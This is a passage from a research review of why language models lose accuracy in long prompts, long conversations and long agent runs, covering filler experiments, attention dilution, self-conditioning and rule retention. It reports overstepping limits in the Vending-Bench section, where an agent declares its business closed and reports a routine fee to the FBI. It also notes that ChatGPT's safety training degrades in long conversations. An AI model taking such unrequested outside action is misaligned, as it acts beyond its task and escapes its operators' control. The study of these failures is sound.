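GraphWalks results also suggest that finding text is no longer the main difficulty for the strongest models. In another version of the test, the model only has to list the points that lead directly to a given point. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on this version at a million tokens, 18 points higher than on the breadth-first version at the same length. It can evidently find most individual connections in an input that long, but loses accuracy when it has to follow one connection to the next.

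Comparisons between companies are harder because each chooses its own tests and settings. Stanford's HELM Long Context tested ten models from five developers on the same five tasks: two from RULER, two from InfiniteBench, and MRCR. It capped inputs at about 128,000 words to fit every model's window. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the lengths at which scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models fell the most.

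## Adding length without adding difficulty

Making a test longer often makes its task harder too. In GraphWalks, for example, a longer prompt contains a larger network, so a lower score could come from the extra tokens or from the extra work. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept each problem the same and added only useless text. The models they tested got worse even when they could repeat the problem word for word, and also when they could not attend to the added text.

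### The same problem with filler in the middle

Du and colleagues split short problems into a question and the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between.

In the simplest of the four tasks, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables, and the question is what three of them add up to. The other three tasks used problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions with four options) and HumanEval (short programs). The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 128,000-token context window, and Mistral 7B, which has a 32,000-token window.

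To check retrieval, the team ran a separate test in which the models first had to copy out the evidence and the question. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without filler. Yet its accuracy at answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

Copying was less reliable on the other tasks. On variable sums, Llama's share of perfect copies fell by 17 points, while its accuracy fell by 85. On GSM8K, the two drops were similar, at 10 and 12 points, so failures to find the evidence could explain much of the lost accuracy there.

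The check also has a weakness, because a model that can copy a passage when told to may still use it poorly when not asked to copy it. The MMLU prompt called for only the number of the right option, which left the model no room to restate the problem before choosing.

### Whitespace, masking and moving the evidence

Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried whitespace, which carries almost no information. They then masked the filler, so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question, but numbered the tokens as if the filler were still visible. In a further test, they put the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence came right before the question. These are the changes in accuracy with 30,000 tokens of filler, in percentage points:

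| Model | Task | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked filler between | Whitespace before both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Variable sums | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| | GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| | MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| | HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Variable sums | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| | GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
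| | MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| | HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Accuracy fell in every case. Essay filler usually reduced it the most, but on all four tasks Llama did worse with masked filler than with visible whitespace. This suggests that models attending to filler is not the only problem.

The individual figures are rough because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. With masked filler, for instance, Llama lost 70 points on variable sums at 26,250 tokens but only 50 at 30,000.

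### Smaller drops in closed models

The team also tested three commercial models with whitespace between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Both models still solved every variable-sum problem.

The results for Claude are less trustworthy. The paper's table gives Claude identical scores on variable sums and HumanEval at every length, starting from 90.2%. That score matches 148 correct answers out of HumanEval's 164 problems, whereas every other model's scores on variable sums are whole percentages. The repeated scores are therefore probably from HumanEval, which would mean that Claude lost 4.8 points there and that its results on variable sums are missing. The model is also listed as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text but Claude 3.5 in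 the table. The appendix doesn't resolve either problem, because its detailed results cover only Llama and Mistral.

Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only become worse at the questions would not score so low, so Claude probably often failed to name an option.

### Attention dilution

Visible filler takes some attention weight from the evidence even if nothing in it resembles the evidence. If one token scores Δ higher than *n* − 1 others that all have the same score, its attention weight is

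$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

If a token's attention score before the softmax is 8 higher than that of every other token, it receives 0.75 of the attention weight in a context of 1,000 tokens, 0.23 in 10,000 and 0.03 in 100,000. This decline in weight as tokens are added is called attention dilution.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dilution must eventually affect every head that attends to the whole text. If δ is the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores, no token can get a weight above

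$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

A transformer has a finite vocabulary and fixed parameters, so δ can't grow without limit, and the bound approaches zero as the text gets longer.

How soon this matters depends on δ, which Veličković and colleagues measured on about 4,000 tokens of program code. In Gemma 2B, the average δ was 5.69, and a head with that spread could give no single token more than about 7% of its attention at that length. But the widest spread was 14.78, at which the bound has no effect until the text reaches 2.6 million tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the sharpest heads lose their focus within today's context windows.

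The team also trained a small network with one attention head to pick out the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Dilution probably explains only part of the drop, since a larger set also tends to contain more items almost as large as the largest.

### Scaling attention scores with length

A natural remedy is to make attention sharper as the text grows. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by the logarithm of the number of tokens and a factor *s* that each head learns:

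$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{(s \ln n)\, s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{(s \ln n)\, s_{il}}}$$

Suppose *s* is 0.145, which leaves the scores unchanged at 1,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the formula multiplies them by 1.67, so a lead of 8 becomes 13.3 and the token's weight is 0.86, compared with 0.03 under ordinary softmax. A token keeps its weight as the text grows if its lead is larger than 1/*s*, which is 6.9 here. A token with a lead of 5 still loses weight, from 0.13 at 1,000 tokens to 0.04 at 100,000, but ordinary softmax would leave it with only 0.0015.

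Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. The model with scaled scores could find a hidden number in texts about ten times as long, while the ordinary model failed on texts not much longer than those in training. But Nakanishi raised RoPE's base fiftyfold before this test without further training, and that change made the ordinary model worse even on short texts. Part of the scaled model's advantage may therefore come from coping better with the new base. Adding the scaling to a finished model helped much less than training with it from the start.

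Researchers disagree about how fast the scores should grow. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive the logarithm from a simplified model. With less scaling, all the tokens' vectors collapse to a single direction, and with more, tokens stop exchanging information. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right amount depends on how many rivals score close to the top. If *N*(*t*) is the number of tokens within *t* of the highest score, including the top one, the multiplier should be of the order of

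$$\max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

If 999 of 1,000 tokens score exactly 1 below the best, the formula gives 6.9. If ten of those 999 instead score only 0.1 below the best, it gives 24, so ten tokens with scores close to the best require more sharpening than hundreds with much lower scores.

Hayase and Karakida found no single rule in real models either. When they ran Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its training length, perplexity was lowest with multipliers that grew as the logarithm raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned the multipliers during training, they grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise attributes the conflicting rules to differences in how the competing scores are distributed.

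No multiplier can correct a wrong ranking. If a distractor scores higher than the evidence, sharpening gives the distractor even more of the weight.

### Separating distance from total length

Dilution can't explain the drops that occur when the filler is masked. Softmax leaves masked tokens out of its sum, so the evidence competes with the same number of tokens as in the short prompt, and only the position numbers differ. Llama and Mistral use RoPE, which is unaffected by shifting the whole text, so the cause must be the greater distance between the evidence and the question. Training includes few examples with such distances, and even fewer with nothing visible in between. The phase-shift experiments showed that even a small gap in the position numbers can change a model's answers.

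When the whitespace comes before the evidence, the evidence is as close to the question as in the short prompt, but the whole prompt is 30,000 tokens longer. Llama still lost 7 to 20 points and Mistral 8 to 17. These losses suggest that total length itself hurts performance, and dilution is one possible mechanism.

The effects of distance and length don't simply add up. Llama lost about 20 points on MMLU from distance alone, about 20 from length alone, and about 20 from both together, when whitespace separated the evidence from the question. Its accuracy with both was still 43%, well above chance, so it had room to fall further. Perhaps any such disturbance mainly affects the questions that the model could only just answer.

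### Visible text as a control

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that masking does not measure how much length itself hurts performance. Liu hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time with the filler visible, so it could handle the distance, but only 48% to 54% of the time with the same filler masked.

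Liu also repeated the masked MMLU test on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose scores fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. The original result holds up in other models, but it may reflect an artificial gap more than anything that occurs in a normal long prompt.

Whitespace is a questionable filler too. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Du and colleagues used only whitespace when they put the evidence next to the question, so the losses in that test could come partly from starting the prompt with thousands of blanks, which is unusual.

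Liu's explanation is competition for attention. When the filler consisted of other statements about secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But Liu drew their subjects from only 51 nouns, so a 32,000-token prompt contained about 50 statements that gave the river a different code, with nothing to indicate which was correct. In shorter prompts without such contradictions, accuracy was 97% to 100%, even though the filler had the same form as the evidence. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the effect of contradictory text than for the effect of similar text.

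Across five small models, the attention weight on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the prediction worsened, while length explained at most 8%. This fits the dilution formula, in which a few high-scoring competing tokens can take more weight than thousands of low-scoring ones. In prompts without contradictions, the attention weight explained at most 10%. Liu measured the weights but did not change them to test whether the answers changed too.

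### Copying the evidence into a new prompt

If the extra tokens cause the harm, removing them should help. Du and colleagues had the model copy the relevant text out of the long prompt, then gave it a new prompt with only the copied text and the question. In the board minutes example, the model would copy the sentence about the warehouse rent and answer from that sentence alone.

On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy without any filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length. On two question-answering tasks from RULER, GPT-4o gained between 0 and 4 points at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

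The method depends on the model copying the right text. Open models often failed to do this on RULER, and Du and colleagues say these models scored lower with the method than when they answered directly. The new prompt is shorter and also removes the gap, so the method's success doesn't show whether length or distance caused the problem.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, for Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma sells software that shortens prompts by finding relevant text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it did publish its code.

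In one experiment, researchers wrote eight versions of a hidden sentence, some worded much like the question and others less so. They measured the similarity with embedding models, which turn text into vectors that can be compared. On short inputs, the better models did well on all eight versions. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the sentences that were less like the question. The position of the sentence made no notable difference. The researchers used only one question for each collection of filler text, so the result might depend on how those questions were worded.

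Distractors also did more harm in longer inputs. Models were asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor contained the best writing advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

Hong and colleagues also found that models retrieved a sentence about writing advice more often when the filler's sentences were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay. This is surprising because the sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. The researchers don't know why this happens, but it suggests that a count of tokens, or even of similar tokens, is not enough to predict how much a given filler will hurt performance.

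A more realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval collection. The models did much better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when given the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap in some models but didn't close it. This comparison doesn't isolate length, because the short version also removed the need to find the relevant parts, and the full history sometimes contained distractors.

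The last task was to copy a text that repeated one word, with a single different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among hundreds of "apple". Accuracy fell in every model as the text grew from 25 to 10,000 words. The models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the start. Some kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit, and at around 500 to 750 words, Gemini models began to produce words that weren't in the text. Because the output had to be as long as the input, longer texts also put more of the model's own writing in its context, so the task can't show whether the longer input or the longer output caused the errors.

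### Irrelevant text and newer models

Adding meaningless text to a prompt now has very little effect on the average accuracy of the best models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four test collections, leaving each question intact at the end of the prompt. Without a reasoning phase, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any collection and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on factual questions but changed by only 0.2 on the other three collections.

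These averages combine losses on some questions with gains on others. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without the invented words and 20 times with them, then subtracted the change expected from chance. On MMLU-Pro exam questions, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall and 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, but improved on others. The affected questions differed from model to model, with no correlation on average, so a developer can't identify them by testing another model. GPT-5.5 was steadier, losing 4 to 12 points on its worst-affected tenth.

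Irrelevant text can also change how long a model reasons. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 mathematics problems of Olympiad standard:

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy with Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
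| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

On a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 89.6%.

In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, Qwen3-32B mentioned the plays briefly or not at all, and the models didn't seem confused by them. With the plays included, Qwen3-32B reached a first answer only slightly sooner than without them, but then spent much less time checking it.

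To see whether the extra text itself caused this, the team took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning so far was identical, so the difference must come from the prompt. But shorter reasoning doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy, because extra checks also worked less well when the irrelevant text was present.

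Something similar may happen when a model gathers its own context. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four leading models on long search tasks. The models abandoned searches or gave low-confidence wrong answers long before their context windows were full. Harder searches also tend to run longer, so length and difficulty again increase together.

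## Long outputs and long conversations

On a long task, much of a model's context is its own earlier output. In the board minutes example, it might summarise forty meetings one by one and then answer questions from those summaries, some of which are wrong. It then has to stay consistent as well as find the right fact.

When a model's output gets worse during a long task, there are at least three possible causes: the context has grown longer, it contains the model's earlier mistakes, and the user may have described the task bit by bit, so the model started without all the requirements. These occur together in ordinary use, so researchers have built artificial conversations in which they control the earlier text to tell the causes apart.

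### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the phase-shift experiments, studied the effect of earlier mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their task needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs many five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total.

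All but the two smallest of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Some decline is inevitable even if a model never gets worse. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the task, its chance of completing *H* steps is $p^H$. The number of steps at which success falls to a given level *s* is therefore

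$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell to half within 15 turns, so its accuracy must have averaged no more than about 95.5% per turn, well below its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Direct measurements confirmed that accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

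To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier replies with totals in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was the same length each time. If accuracy with an error-free history was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, length was the likely cause. Any further drop with a history that contained errors had to come from the errors.

They found both effects and named the second one self-conditioning. Larger models overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have more than 200 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, but they got worse as the share of mistakes in it rose.

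Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and after a long run of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The same tendency lets a model learn a task from correct examples in its prompt, and larger models are better at this, which could explain why size doesn't help. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and its scoring makes another possible. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that noticed an old mistake and went back to the true total would therefore be marked wrong for that turn.

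Reasoning models behaved differently. With their thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. This may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded the models for correct answers rather than likely continuations, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which suggests that the training matters.

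Asking a model to recheck its total before each turn did not reliably fix the problem. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made mistakes in the checks. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns worked much better. But this shortens the context as well as removing earlier mistakes, and it suits this task only because the model needs just the latest total.

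Self-conditioning may also have contributed to the failures in Chroma's repeated-words task, where some models kept writing the common word until they ran out of space. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in agents by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence than the running totals, since an agent may also repeat a mistake simply because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

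### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A conversation can also go wrong while it is still short. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces that a user might mention one at a time. One example is a school math problem about a boy who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be until he is ready. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will probably give three hours.

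The researchers split 600 instructions from six kinds of task into pieces and tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each condition. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in most tasks and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model could attempt an answer at any turn, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out.

Splitting an instruction changes its wording and could lose information. As a control, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. On average, the models kept 95% of their original score with the list but lost 39% of it in conversation. These are the scores of two of the stronger models, out of 100:

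| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, original | As a list | In conversation | o3, original | As a list | In conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 | 92.0 | 83.3 | 35.4 |
| Calls to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 |
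| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 21.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 26.5 |

Length explains little of this, because only the summaries involved long inputs and most models were limited to 1,000 tokens per reply. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in just two pieces.

The models could usually still do the tasks, but not consistently. Laban and Hayashi took the 90th and 10th percentiles of ten runs on each instruction as the best and worst scores. The best scores fell by only 16% on average, while the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points. Removing the deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words still left a gap of about 30 points in conversations, because even tiny differences in an early turn can change the later ones.

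Answering too early seems to be part of the problem. On Python functions and mathematics, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth, even though waiting left them fewer chances to hit on the right answer. This is only a correlation, and some instructions may both invite early answers and be harder. The models also seem to have patched their old answers instead of starting again. Even correct programs were 27% longer when written in conversation than when written from the full instruction.

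Another test gives better evidence that the earlier turns do harm. At the end of a split conversation, the user restated all the pieces in one message, as in the list, but the failed conversation stayed in the model's context. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on average over four tasks, compared with 90.9 for the list alone and 59.1 for the conversation without the restatement. For GPT-4o-mini the scores were 66.5, 84.4 and 50.4. The restatement recovered about half of the loss, though part of that gain may come from the extra attempt. The other half remained even though the model now had all the information in one place.

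This resembles self-conditioning, since the model's earlier answers seem to make its later ones worse. But here reasoning didn't help, and the performance of the two models that the researchers classed as reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions that the user had never confirmed. A model can avoid an old arithmetic mistake by redoing the sum, but it can't use the same method to find out that the user has more to say.

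The summaries also showed a version of the lost-in-the-middle effect. In each turn, the user supplied new documents and the model updated its summary, citing its sources. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 8% were to documents from the second or third.

Taking several turns does not in itself make a model's output worse. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German text no worse when they received it two sentences at a time than when they received it all at once. A new sentence hardly changes the translation of the earlier ones, unlike in programming, where a new condition can change the entire program.

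Laban and Hayashi think they underestimated the problem, because their simulated users were more helpful than many real ones and always supplied every detail eventually. However, they did not warn the models that more details would follow, and they acknowledge that a warning would probably have changed the models' behaviour.

### A simulated vending machine business

A long agent run combines length with errors and information that arrives late. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email, has a helper program fill the machine, and sets prices. Each step is easy, but a full run takes 2,000 messages and processes about 25 million tokens. The model can see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at any moment, though it has tools for keeping notes.

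Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who played once, for five hours, reached $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model failed in some runs.

Many of these failures began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the model assumed that the goods had arrived. They hadn't, so the helper program reported an error, and the model started looking for someone to fix the problem when it only had to wait. In one run, Claude declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In another, o3-mini began describing its commands in sentences instead of issuing them, and continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. That looks like self-conditioning, because each useless message became an example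 for the next, but nobody edited the history to test it. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, but much later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson also asked whether the agents failed because their memory was full. They compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the day on which its history reached the 30,000-token limit:

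| Model | Sales stop (day) | Memory full (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and the researchers conclude that growing input length cannot be the whole explanation. This is weak evidence, because removing one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to 0.81. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that a full memory causes failure. Both columns count days, so a model that does more per day will tend to fill its memory sooner and also have more chances to go wrong.

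The gaps for individual models are more convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped before theirs was. The limit was also far below the 100,000 or more tokens these models accepted. Length may still have played some part, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory when the researchers compared limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens.

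These models are long out of date, and harder versions of the test have followed. *AutoVend* (2026) mentions both Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year, and an arena where several agents compete.

*MIRAGE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled experiment with newer agents, also found no simple decline with length. It showed agents a fixed set of charts and screenshots, then asked the same 200 questions at four stages of the conversation. The first three stages differed in how much filler followed the images. The last came after compaction, when a summary had replaced the older part of the history. Across seven models, results did not worsen steadily from one stage to the next, and compaction caused different failures than added length did. Agents also got some answers right by guessing from what was left in their context, without finding the source.

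### Recalling a rule and keeping it

Users often state a rule once and expect it to hold for the rest of the conversation. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether models keep such rules. For example, the user might start by requiring exactly three bullet points in every answer, then ask more questions on the same topic without repeating the rule, including some that encourage longer answers. Other rules covered numbers, facts to remember, a persona, or conditions such as never recommending a product above a certain price.

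The main test covered seven models and conversations of up to 12 turns. A response passed only if it both followed the rule and did what the user had just asked. The average pass rate barely fell, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Pass rates varied much more between models, from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

Whenever a model failed, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation as it stood before the failed response and asked the model to list its current rules. They asked only in the copy so that the question could not act as a reminder. In 70 of 79 failures (88.6%), the model correctly stated the rule it had broken. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% without it.

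A model can therefore recall a commitment without keeping it. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that models solved problems less often in long prompts, even when they could copy the problem word for word. A needle test would miss this kind of failure because it only checks whether the model can find the text.

The exact share is uncertain because the recall question may partly measure whether a model will repeat its instructions. In a smaller check with ten conversations per model, Gemini never stated the rule when asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated it only once, although it followed the rule in six of the ten conversations, and in at least one case it refused to reveal the rule.

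Zhu and Yuan also ran a pilot with longer conversations, using 40 scenarios and three models. These are the percentages of responses that passed:

| Turn | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 96 | 54 |
| 20 | 100 | 92.5 | 47.5 |
| 30 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 40 |
| 50 | 95 | 82.5 | 32.5 |

All three models' scores decline, but the table is based on small counts. Between turns 20 and 50, DeepSeek's score fell by two scenarios out of 40, GPT-5.4's by four and Gemini's by six. The turn-12 row isn't directly comparable with the other three, because it repeats the results of the main test, and 96% is not a possible score with 40 scenarios.

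A follow-up without Gemini found less decline. It tested six models on 12 rules about numbers, formats and conditions, and scored only whether the models followed them. Average compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. GPT-5.4 followed 11 of the 12 rules at turns 12 and 50, and all of them at turn 30. Some of GPT-5.4's decline in the pilot may therefore reflect poorer answers rather than broken rules, or the choice of scenarios.

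In the follow-up, the models recalled every numerical rule at turn 50 but followed only 79% of them. All five failures involved counting something in the response. A model can get such a count wrong in its first reply, so these failures may be due more to the difficulty of counting while writing than to the length of the conversation.

Long conversations can also weaken commitments that come from a model's developer. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

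The statement gives no measurements and doesn't identify a cause. Length alone could be the cause, or the model could be following the pattern of its own earlier replies. The user's situation may also emerge only gradually, like a split instruction. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to address that last possibility by helping the model detect risk that builds up over time.

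### Why agents still complete longer tasks

Despite these problems, agents now complete much longer tasks than they did in 2025. The research group METR measures this by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the time horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that models were still improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, but that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

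The individual time horizon estimates are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is firmer than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

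A model can become less accurate as it works and still complete longer tasks than its predecessor. In the formula of Sinha and colleagues, raising accuracy per step from 99% in an older model to 99.9% in a newer one extends the task length a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. If the newer model's error rate instead starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.001 percentage points with every step, that length is about 285 steps. This is still about four times the older model's length, even though the newer model's error rate has nearly quadrupled by then.

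Reasoning has also greatly increased the number of steps a model can take in one reply. In the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not reliably add more than six numbers at once, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but a software agent can often run its program, see that it fails and correct it. Most of METR's tasks allow this. A model gets no such signal at the moment it goes wrong if a user reveals a condition late or a supplier's delivery is a few hours away. Progress is also more uneven on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

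Completing a task half the time is also a much lower standard than users expect of a safeguard or a standing rule. If the error rate were constant, a model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Real error rates vary between and within tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a model could finish a day's programming more than half the time and still break a simple rule in one conversation out of twenty.

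## Remedies in training, in attention and in what is put in the prompt

To help a model make better use of a long prompt, a developer can train it differently, adjust its attention as it runs, or shorten the prompt. All three approaches have raised scores, but some of the evidence comes from 2023 models, which had a much stronger position bias than current ones.

### Training with evidence at every depth

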